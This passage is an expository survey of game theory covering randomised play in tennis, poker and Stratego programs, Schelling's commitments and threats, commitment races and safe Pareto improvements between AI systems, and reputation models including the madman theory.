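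Two more recent papers reach a different conclusion by comparing serves in more detail. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best male servers and separates important points, such as those that could soon lose the server a game, from the rest. It rejects equilibrium with 95% confidence for six of the ten. Most used their best serves more often on important points. Nearly all of this evidence disappears when the same test ignores how important each point is.

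It may still be rational for a server to save his best serve for the most important points, since receivers may get better at returning a serve the more they see it. The result is therefore clearer evidence against treating each point as a separate game than against the players' rationality.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, distinguish three serve directions and let the result of a serve depend on the score and the two previous serves. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better serve directions. Small gains on each point produce larger gains in games won, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games instead of 50%.

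The 91.5% figure assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving in the same way, so it is not a realistic forecast. Anderson and colleagues advise players not to adopt the strategy, since a receiver would eventually learn it. They also found smaller but significant gains from mixed strategies that are harder to detect, and these gains are better evidence that the players could improve.

Evidence from other settings is also divided. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found departures from equilibrium in baseball and American football. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) reported in *Experientia Docet* that professional footballers played an abstract laboratory game very close to equilibrium, while students did not. Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not replicate this, and Wooders (2010) argued that the original data did not fit equilibrium either. Professionals seem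 to learn roughly the right frequencies in their own sport, but there is little reason to think this makes them good at randomizing in general.

### Erratic escape

Some prey animals also benefit from being unpredictable. Humphries and Driver (1970), in *Protean Defence by Prey Animals*, collected cases of animals that zigzag, spin or change direction irregularly when chased. Some moths loop and dive when they hear a bat's calls. Zigzagging stops the predator from heading to where the prey is about to be, though it looks like a poor way to flee because it covers less ground than a straight line.

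An animal can be unpredictable even if it uses only a few escape directions. Domenici and colleagues (2008) found that cockroaches tend to run from a threat at one of a few preferred angles, and that which one is hard to predict. As with the bird storing energy for the night, the animal does not need to understand the strategy, because predators catch the more predictable individuals more often.

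### How poker programs came to bluff

Computer programs learned to bluff without any rule telling them to. The main method for poker was counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007). A program plays against itself and repeats these steps:

1. At each decision, it calculates what each available action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
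2. It subtracts what its own current mix of actions earned. The difference is its regret for not having taken that action.
3. It adds the regret to a running total for that action, giving more weight to situations that the cards and the opponent's play make more likely.
4. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

Suppose in the one-bet game the bettor bluffs with 20% of her worthless hands and the caller calls 30% of the time. A bluff earns $40 on average and giving up earns nothing, so her mix earns $8. Her regret is $32 for not bluffing and −$8 for not giving up. If these are her first totals, she will bluff with every worthless hand in the next round. Calling then becomes more profitable than folding, so the caller's regret for not calling grows and he calls more, which makes bluffing less profitable, and so on.

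The strategies can keep swinging back and forth, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, their averages over all rounds approach an equilibrium. In this game, the equilibrium is to bluff with half the worthless hands and call half the time. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) checks the method on von Neumann's game because its exact solution is known.

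Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, applied this approach to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. It first computed a strategy for a simplified version of the game, then worked out a more detailed strategy during play. In January 2017, it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

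Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played against five opponents at a time. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that Pluribus still won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against professionals.

DeepNash, an AI system from DeepMind, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. It trained by playing against itself, which can lead to cycling between strategies, as when players keep switching between rock, paper and scissors. To prevent this, its training penalised it for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once its play settled, the strategy it had reached became the new reference, and the process repeated. Perolat and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering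 the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning* that DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert human players online.

In one game of Stratego, DeepNash chased a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the highest-ranking piece. Its opponent attacked with a Spy, which can capture the highest-ranking piece but not a Scout, and lost the Spy. As in poker, the bluff worked because DeepNash also chased pieces when it could capture them.

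### Language models at the poker table

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so their training may include a lot of writing about bluffing but no practice at it. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, first trained a model to imitate good play and then rewarded it for individual steps. Its reasoning became more like an expert's, but its play was still not accurate by game-theoretic standards. Their ToolPoker system, which lets the model use outside tools, played better, and its explanations matched game-theoretic principles more closely.

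Other researchers have tried to build the skill into the model. *SpinGPT* (2025) trains a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, first on the play of professionals and then on hands from a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. *PokerSkill* (2026) claims that language models can play at an expert level without training or solvers.

Winning at poker is weak evidence that a model bluffs well. A model that never bluffs can beat opponents who call too often, and luck largely determines the results of short matches. If the result of each hand has a standard deviation of ten big blinds, it takes about 150,000 hands to distinguish a player who wins five big blinds per 100 hands from one who breaks even. Researchers can reduce that number by estimating how much of each result was due to luck and subtracting it.

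A more direct test would have a model play the one-bet game thousands of times with different bet sizes. The model should bluff with about a third of its worthless hands when the bet is half the pot and about half of them when the bet equals the pot. Its previous choices should not help predict the next one. A model could explain these frequencies correctly and still fail the test by bluffing in a predictable pattern.

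## How giving up options can improve the result

Being predictable often helps in bargaining, unlike in poker, where a player bluffs at random so that her opponent can't predict what she holds. Schelling argued that someone who visibly binds herself to one course of action can do better than someone who stays free to choose, because the other side then has to plan around her. A commitment in this sense is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options to change what others do.

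Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, but not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces Schelling's 1956 essay to bargaining over aid between allies. Schelling extended the idea to military conflict only after he began working with the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, in 1957.

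### Moving first in a duopoly

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price in dollars is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If one firm makes q units and the other makes r, the first earns

q(12 − q − r),

which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. When the firms choose at the same time, each output is a best response to the other only if both make 4. The price is then $4 and each firm earns $16.

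Suppose firm A can fix its output, q, first, and its rival sees it. The rival will respond with (12 − q)/2, so A earns q(12 − q)/2, which is highest when q is 6. The rival then produces 3 units, the price is $3, and A earns $18 while the rival earns $9.

Once the rival has chosen to produce 3, A could earn $20.25 by cutting its own output to 4.5. But a rival that expected this cut would produce more than 3, and if A could always revise its output, both firms would end up producing 4. Committing earns A an extra $2 only because A can't cut its output later to earn another $2.25.

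A commitment doesn't have to fix the exact output. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies leaders who can only rule out some of their own actions, and concludes that the form of a commitment matters more than commitment itself. In the duopoly, A does as well by ruling out any output below 6 as by committing to exactly 6, since it will never want to make more than that. Ruling out outputs above 6 gains it nothing, because A could still make 4 and the rival would expect it to.

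Both firms have the same reason to commit. If each fixes its output at 6 before learning what the other has done, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

### Threats and promises

Firm A commits to the same output whatever its rival does, whereas threats and promises depend on what the other side does. A threat commits someone to hurt the other side if it doesn't comply, even though she would rather not when the time comes. If she would want to do so anyway, she is only giving a warning. A promise commits her to benefit the other side if it does comply, even though she will then be tempted not to.

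People can suffer from being unable to make binding promises. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim. The victim would gladly stay silent in return, but has no way to bind himself to silence. If the victim has committed a crime, he could confess it to the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. Companies' right to be sued is useful for a similar reason, since few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court.

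Extortion needs both a threat and a promise. The victim pays only if he believes that refusing will bring harm and paying will prevent it.

### What makes a commitment work

A commitment works only if it is hard to undo and the other side sees and believes it before deciding.

Because a commitment must come before the other side acts, the target of a threat can defend himself simply by acting before anyone can make it. Because the other side must also see the commitment, a person who can't receive messages may have an advantage. Suppose a man and a woman bargain by post and only he can receive letters. She can commit herself without fear that a letter from him will stop her, as long as he knows she can't be reached.

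Vague terms make a threat hard to believe. If someone threatens to punish "serious" violations, both sides will want to call a violation minor once it has happened, and the target can foresee this. Schelling therefore advised threatening to punish visible acts, such as carrying a weapon. He also suggested splitting a large threat into small ones. For example, a government is more likely to cut aid slightly after each misuse than to end it altogether.

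Even a contract can be easy to undo. After the house buyer bets $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller can offer the person who took the bet a small payment to cancel it. She should accept, because she will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. The buyer could make this harder by betting with many people, since the seller would then have to find and pay them all.

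Some devices remove an option entirely. A time lock stops a bank manager from opening the vault for a robber. A police officer who writes a driver's number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to him can no longer give in to the driver's threats. Others leave the option open but make it less attractive. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour may tell their members that anything much below $2 would be a failure, so that they would lose their jobs if they accepted less. Someone can also stake their reputation on standing firm, or be so visibly angry that others expect revenge.

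Delegation gives the decision to an agent with different aims. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has future claims to think about. In the duopoly, suppose A's owner hires a manager and judges him on profit plus $3 for each unit sold. The manager's best output is (15 − r)/2, where r is the rival's output. Even if the firms choose at the same time, he produces 6 units and the rival produces 3, so the owner earns $18 before the manager's pay.

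Fershtman and Judd analysed this kind of contract in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). It works only if the rival knows about the contract and doesn't expect the owner to change it secretly. Both owners have an incentive to use it. If both do, the equilibrium bonus is $2.40 a unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns $11.52, which is less than it would earn if neither owner could delegate.

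### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are not credible, because carrying them out would ruin the person who made them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed threatening a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding and 100 in a disaster. If defiance leads to disaster with probability p, the target loses 100p on average by defying. Yielding is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 10%.

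In one of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. This can work because the danger grows gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the hitchhiker would know that the driver had no reason to reach 60.

Schelling thought that limited wars worked in much the same way. Even if neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would choose all-out war, fighting in Europe could start one through a false alarm or a misread order. Each escalation would raise that risk, so a government could pressure its enemy without having to choose mutual destruction.

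A limited risk also protects the threatener if she has misjudged her target. Suppose she values success at 10 and disaster at -100, and there is a 20% chance that the target will defy any threat, perhaps because he misunderstands it or can no longer back down.

| Risk of disaster if the target defies her | Her average result | Highest chance of unavoidable defiance at which the threat is worth making |
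|---|---|---|
| 100% | −12 | 9% |
| 50% | −2 | 17% |
| 11% | +5.8 | 48% |
| 5% | −5 | None, because the target always defies her |

She should therefore choose a risk only slightly above the minimum. Even at 11%, if the target defies her, her average loss is 11, which is more than she stood to gain. She may also run part of the risk before the target has had time to comply, as the driver does while the hitchhiker decides.

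Surviving one such crisis is little evidence that the next will be safe. If targets defied ten threats that each carried an 11% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 69%.

The 10% figure also assumes that the target judges the risk correctly and that the threat doesn't change how much he loses by yielding. A public threat could make yielding humiliating. If that raised his loss from 10 to 30, the threatener would need a risk above 30%. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, and that his approach substitutes technique for political insight. Schelling's arithmetic is sound, but it is useful only to someone who already understands how the other side sees its choices.

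### When the rival sees imperfectly

Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that a slight error in observation can destroy the advantage of moving first. A smaller version of the duopoly shows why. Firm A can make 6 or 4 units, and the rival can make 3 or 4.

| | Rival makes 3 | Rival makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A makes 6 | A earns $18, rival $9 | A earns $12, rival $8 |
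| A makes 4 | A earns $20, rival $15 | A earns $16, rival $16 |

If the rival sees A's output perfectly, A makes 6 and the rival makes 3. Suppose instead that the rival gets a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If it is certain that A will make 6, it will dismiss a report of 4 as a mistake and make 3 anyway. A can then switch to 4 and earn $20. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises is for both to make 4, as if the rival had seen nothing. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) describes the same logic, in which the second player stops trusting any signal from the first.

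Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. When errors are rare, there is also a mixed equilibrium close to the original result. In this example, A makes 6 units 99% of the time and 4 units 1% of the time. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be true or false, so the rival can't dismiss it. He responds by making 4 about 51% of the time, which is just enough to stop A from gaining by making 4 more often. A earns about $17.97 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Such an equilibrium exists as long as reports are wrong no more than 20% of the time.

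The game has more than one equilibrium, so a theory must also explain why players would reach this one. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theoretical argument for selecting it. In *Perfect versus Imperfect Observability* (2000), Huck and Müller tested a similar game in the laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

The advantage can also survive if A's costs vary and only A knows them. The rival then can't work out A's output in advance, so it has a reason to pay attention to the report. Maggi (1999) showed that such private information can restore at least part of the value of commitment.

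Commitments to a mixed strategy are more fragile, because others can only infer the probabilities from a limited number of past moves. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives one example in which this uncertainty eliminates the leader's advantage and another in which the leader can gain from the uncertainty. Commitment can therefore still help when others are slightly wrong about the leader's strategy, but it may help little if she needs them to know it exactly.

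### Chicken and commitment races

A greater danger is that both sides commit. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version in which each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, she gets 5 and the other gets 1.

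A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel first gets a payoff of 5, because the other driver's best response is then to swerve. If both throw away their wheels at once, they crash.

The ability to commit can leave both drivers worse off. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which each driver dares with probability 1/6, gets 2.67 on average, and crashes in 2.8% of games. Suppose instead that each driver has one chance to commit to daring before the game, without seeing whether the other is doing the same. If only one commits, the other sees it and swerves. If neither does, they play as before. In the corresponding equilibrium, each driver commits about 19% of the time, gets only 2.35 on average, and crashes in 5.4% of games.

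*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who care only about future consequences are especially prone to commitment races. They give in to commitments they learn about, since resisting would only hurt them, and they exploit others who will give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, even though waiting and thinking longer would lead to a wiser commitment.

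Even agents that commit only to resist unfair demands can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but use different standards of fairness. Suppose they must divide $100, and one has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, gives $33 to the one that can use only $50 and $67 to the other. If each commits to the standard that favours it, they demand $117 in total.

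Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make lasting commitments more easily than people do, because a developer or the system itself could change its code. He argues that even a clever agent might not foresee the disaster, because the pressure to commit applies early, before the agent has thought everything through. He considers the problem a serious possibility but isn't certain that it is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claimed that a superintelligent AI could escape the pressure to commit first by refusing to model its rival until it had made its own commitment. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster. Refusing to model a rival protects an agent from being pressured into concessions, but if both sides do it, they may commit to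 incompatible demands.

### Delays, excuses and conditional commitments

The simplest remedy is to make commitment harder. Schelling noted that two parties who fear a deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can stake its public reputation on standing firm. A compulsory waiting period could give each side time to see a conflicting commitment and withdraw its own. Both measures work only if neither side can make a binding commitment outside the agreed rules.

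When two sides have made incompatible commitments, both usually want a way out. One side can help the other by interpreting the other's original demand in a way that lets it concede. Schelling warned that they may still fail to get out, because each way out leads to a different settlement. Each side must also decide whether to carry out a threat that has already failed.

Conditional commitments are meant to avoid the deadlock. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A player can make a commitment to cooperate on the condition that the other has made the same commitment. This assumes that each can check the other's commitment, and that at least one of them can make their commitment depend on the other's without creating an endless loop.

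Commitment doesn't solve the problem of choosing among agreements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that, according to results known as folk theorems, players with suitable commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what she could secure alone. In chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 3 to each on average. But a driver who thinks the other will swerve anyway expects to get 5 without the coin, so she will refuse.

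Another weakness of a clause that cancels a commitment in case of conflict is that it helps only if neither side can exploit it. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But if one expects the other to back down, it can demand more, so both may prefer to keep their commitments unconditional.

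### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is to make conflict less harmful without settling who should win. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the players would have behaved in the original game, so they don't have to agree on how it would have gone.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an option to chicken to show how this can work. The second driver can concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8. She would never choose this on her own, because swerving always pays her more, but it produces a larger total for the two to share. They then agree to the following procedure:

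1. Each driver secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper.
2. They reveal the papers at the same time.
3. They carry out a result that they have already agreed for that pair of choices, including any payment between them.

| Choices on paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
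| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5/12 chance of really crashing and a 7/12 chance of both swerving, for an average payoff of −2 each.

The agreement halves every original payoff and then adds 2.5. This doesn't change either driver's preferences among gambles, so each has as much reason to dare as before. If they play the equilibrium in which each dares with probability 1/6, their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

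The argument for the agreement assumes that the drivers can bind themselves jointly and transfer payoffs, and that they will play the new game as they would have played the old one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes the same assumption about play for commitments that others can verify only afterwards. That assumption is reasonable for players who respond only to the structure of the incentives, but people might dare more often once a crash looks milder, even though the rewards for daring have shrunk in proportion.

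Without the option to concede, payments between the drivers can't produce a safe improvement in this game, because every result except a crash already gives them the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider. If both drivers write "dare", they actually swerve, get 3 each, and each pay the outsider 12. This leaves them with −9 each, as in a crash, but the outsider gets the 24 that a crash would have destroyed. At equilibrium, both write "dare" with probability 1/36, so the contract is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers could sell it in advance and split the money. The sale must not affect how they play, and the outsider must have no way to influence them.

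Other versions change what an agent cares about or what happens after a failed negotiation. An agent with a surrogate goal treats threats against something otherwise unimportant to it as seriously as threats against what it really values. If a threatener targets the surrogate goal and carries out the threat, he does less real damage. This assumes the threatener believes the new goal is genuine and has a reason to target it. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments.

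*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes agents bargaining through programs that can respond to one another. Each program first makes its usual demands. If those demands would lead to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes a less destructive result, which they accept if their proposals match. The agents must be able to verify each other's programs, and their original demands must not depend on whether renegotiation is available.

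That last condition may be hard to meet. An agent that expects conflict to do little harm may demand more, much as an insured driver may take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to accept safe improvements only from counterparts who won't demand more as a result, and says it is still unclear how agents would check this.

Players may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds on randomly generated two-player games and found that payments made improvements possible much more often. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among improvements, because they allowed one player to take more of the gain at the other's expense. Players who agree to avoid bargaining over the original game can therefore end up bargaining over the improvement, though both will gain from any of the options if they can settle on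 one.

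## Reputations for irrationality and the madman theory

Someone who can't commit to a threat can still try to make it believable by carrying out similar threats while others watch. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a case, which he called the chain store paradox, where this looks like an obviously good idea but standard game theory rules it out.

A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, and each earns 2, or start a price war, and each earns 0.

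In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share the market, and the last rival therefore enters. The 19th rival can foresee this. A price war in town 19 can't change what happens in town 20, so the chain will share the market in town 19 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain earns 40.

A manager who fought the early entrants could do much better. If her threats kept the first 17 rivals out and she shared the market in the last three towns, the chain would earn 91. Even if ten of those 17 rivals entered and she fought them all, it would earn 41. Selten accepted that the backward argument was logically correct, but he thought real people would sensibly ignore it.

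### A small chance of facing a fighter

In 1982, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* showed that deterrence can be fully rational. Both papers dropped the assumption that rivals know exactly what the chain wants. Suppose the rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is a commitment type, a player who always follows one fixed strategy regardless of its payoff. Here, that strategy is to start a price war with every entrant. Otherwise, the chain is an ordinary one with Selten's payoffs.

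A rival earns 1 by staying out. If it enters, it earns 2(1 − f) on average, where f is the probability of a price war, so it stays out if f is above 1/2. The solution again starts from the last town:

1. With one town left, an ordinary chain won't fight, so f equals p. The rival stays out if p is above 1/2.
2. With two towns left and p below 1/2, a price war costs an ordinary chain 2, but keeping the last rival out would gain it 3. If it always fought, a price war would tell the last rival nothing, and he would enter anyway. If it never fought, a price war would prove that the chain was a commitment type, so an ordinary chain would profit by starting one. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that the last rival, after seeing a price war, thinks it 50% likely that he faces a commitment type. That makes the total probability of a price war 2p, since p/2p = 1/2. The rival stays out if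 2p is above 1/2, so p must be above 1/4.
3. With three towns left, a price war has to raise the rivals' belief to 1/4. When p is below 1/4, the total probability of one is therefore 4p, and the rival stays out if p is above 1/8.

The first of n rivals stays out if p is above (1/2)ⁿ, so each extra town halves the probability the chain needs to deter that rival. The threshold is about 0.1% for ten rivals and about one in a million for Selten's 20.

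| Rivals left | Belief needed to keep the next one out | Next rival's choice if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Stays out |
| 7 | 0.8% | Stays out |
| 6 | 1.6% | Enters |
| 3 | 12.5% | Depends on whether the chain has fought |
| 1 | 50% | Depends on whether the chain has fought |

With ten towns and a p of 1%, the first four rivals stay out. The fifth enters, because the chance of a price war has fallen to 32%. An ordinary chain earns 5 in each of the first four towns, and in the last six it averages what it would earn by sharing. It makes 32 in all, compared with 20 if everyone knew it was ordinary. With 20 towns, it still earns 5 in each town before the last six, so it makes 82 instead of 40.

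An ordinary chain imitates the fighter early because one price war then protects its profits in many later towns. It would certainly fight the first entrant, and the rivals know this, so it seldom has to fight. Near the end, a price war still costs 2 but protects much less, so the chain begins to choose at random between fighting and sharing the market. Once it shares a market, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and all the remaining rivals enter.

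### How far the result extends

A sceptic could object that the model predicts deterrence only because it includes a fighter. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) supported this objection by showing that a theorist who chooses a suitable irrational type can justify almost any outcome of a long game, as long as each player gets more than she could guarantee herself.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) gave a partial answer in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. They considered a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that she is committed to the action she would most like to be bound to. If she is patient enough, she gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as she would by publicly binding herself to that action. This holds whatever other odd types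 the opponents think she might be.

The bound holds because a player can surprise her opponents only a limited number of times. A rival enters only if it thinks a price war is at most 50% likely. If the chain then fights, the probability that rivals assign to it being a commitment type at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six price wars raise that probability to at least 64%, after which nobody enters. A chain that fought every entrant would therefore face at most six of them, and in 100 towns it would make at least 470 of a possible 500.

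However, the opponents must be able to see clearly what she does. Cripps, Mailath and Larry Samuelson (2004) showed that when opponents see her actions only imperfectly, they eventually work out what type she is. An ordinary player can then profit from imitating a fighter for a long time, but not forever.

### When both sides may be stubborn

The chain's rivals have no reputations of their own to build. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul studied bargaining between two people, each of whom might be a stubborn type who never lowers her demand.

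Suppose two people are dividing $100, each has demanded $60, and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. Each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is stubborn. An ordinary bargainer who gives in gets $40, so waiting another day costs her 40 cents. If the other gives in first, she gets $20 more, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that happening is at least 2% a day.

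In equilibrium, each side gives in at random at that rate. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely she really is stubborn, and after about 230 days only stubborn bargainers are left. The dispute lasts about 25 days on average. Each ordinary bargainer expects to get $40, the same as if she had given in at once. An even split would have given each $50. Being able to pass for stubborn makes both worse off, much as in the commitment race between drivers who can throw away their steering wheels.

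A small difference in reputation matters a great deal. If one side is 2% likely to be stubborn and the other is 1% likely, the second gives in immediately half the time. The first then expects $50, and the second still expects $40. A bargainer benefits here from seeming more stubborn than the other side, so a reputation loses its value once the opponent has an equal one.

### Ellsberg, Schelling and Nixon

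Nuclear threats raise the chain's problem in its worst form, because a government that carried one out might destroy its own country, and it would have no later opponents to deter. The madman theory holds that a leader can make such threats believable by seeming irrational.

The strategist Daniel Ellsberg set out the theory in *The Political Uses of Madness*, a 1959 lecture about a blackmailer who threatens war. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus explains that Ellsberg described two ways the blackmailer could seem mad. He could be unpredictable, so that his target believes he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". A 1% risk of war is enough to make yielding the better choice if war would be more than 100 times as bad for the target as yielding. Or he could be perfectly consistent but have unusual aims, for example by not minding the harm war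 would do. Ellsberg later said that he had meant to warn Americans about how their enemies might behave, and had never thought the approach advisable for an American leader.

Schelling made the same point with the examples of an anarchist and patients in mental hospitals. People believe them when they threaten to harm themselves. Unlike Ellsberg, Schelling did not distinguish between kinds of madness.

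The name "madman theory" came from Richard Nixon, according to a memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. He predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would then be in Paris within two days, begging for peace.

In October 1969, President Nixon's administration secretly raised the readiness of American forces around the world and sent 18 bombers with nuclear weapons to fly near the Soviet border for three days. The peace agreement with North Vietnam came more than three years later. In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri (2003) called the operation ineffective because they thought the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had not understood Nixon's message, and dangerous because moving so many nuclear forces risked an accident. The case is a poor test of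 the madman theory because some officials later explained the alert as an attempt to stop a Soviet attack on China.

### Four ways to seem mad

McManus argues that whether the theory holds depends on why people call a leader mad. Some leaders seem to calculate rationally but want extreme things. Others seem to act on anger, moods or delusions without weighing the consequences. Either trait may be limited to a particular issue or provocation, or affect everything the leader does.

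| | Extreme aims | Does not always weigh consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Over one issue or when provoked | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Possibly helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| In everything | Harmful (Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush) | Harmful (Muammar al-Qaddafi against Reagan) |

A leader who cares extremely about one issue is almost certain to fight over it, so his threats are believable. His opponents can also give in without expecting further demands. A leader who merely might lose his temper when defied makes a weaker threat, because some opponents who would yield if war were certain will risk it when it is only possible.

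A leader with extreme aims on every issue is likely to keep making demands. If conceding to each demand does the target 10 units of harm and a war would do 100, the target should give in to one demand but not to 11 in a row. A leader who attacks on a whim gives his opponents even less reason to comply, because what he does hardly depends on what they do.

McManus's example of a successful madman is Hitler in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had privately called Hitler "half mad", but told the cabinet after meeting him that he showed no signs of insanity. British officials thought Hitler cared extremely strongly about uniting Germans, and hoped he wanted nothing more. Britain and France gave him the territory. In March 1939 he occupied Prague, which ended that hope, and Britain soon promised to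 defend Poland.

Four cases cannot establish the theory, especially since McManus chose leaders she already knew had such reputations. She presents the cases only as a check on whether her argument is plausible, and notes that other factors, such as how determined the opponents were, also affected the results.

### Why seeming mad can backfire

The main theoretical objection to the madman theory is that a threat, as in extortion, also needs a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. A leader whom others believe to be mad may easily make a believable threat but be unable to make that promise believable.

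Suppose again that yielding costs the target 10 and war costs it 100, and that a target that yields may be attacked anyway.

| How the target sees the leader | Chance of war if it defies him | Chance of war if it yields | Average loss from defying | Average loss from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0% | 5 | 10 |
| Mad about this issue | 60% | 0% | 60 | 10 |
| Mad about everything | 80% | 75% | 80 | 85 |

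Of the three leaders, the target should yield only to the one who is mad about a single issue. The leader who is mad about everything makes the most believable threat, but the target does better to defy him. Complying is worthwhile only if defiance raises the chance of war by more than ten percentage points, however high that chance already is.

If a concession would weaken the target in a later war, the target may prefer to fight at once. Kydd and McManus (2017) found in a formal model that, for this reason, a leader who minds war less can have more trouble getting his way peacefully.

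Reputation models avoid the problem by assuming that the chain's commitment type fights everyone who enters but leaves everyone else alone, so rivals know how to stay safe. If it also started price wars in towns where nobody had challenged it, its reputation would give rivals much less reason to stay out. Acharya and Grillo's *War with Crazy Types* (2015), however, includes a reckless madman who makes unreasonable demands and always takes the most aggressive option. In their model a rational leader can sometimes gain by imitating him, but McManus cautions that such results depend on a narrow definition of madness and on how the modeller sets up the bargaining.

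### What leaders' records show

To test the theory on many leaders, McManus measured how often the press called each one mad. According to the *Online Appendix to “Crazy like a Fox?”*, research assistants searched major English-language newspapers from 1986 to 2010 for the words crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable and erratic near a mention of a leader. They left out negated descriptions and leaders' remarks about themselves. McManus then adjusted the counts for how much coverage each leader's country would normally get.

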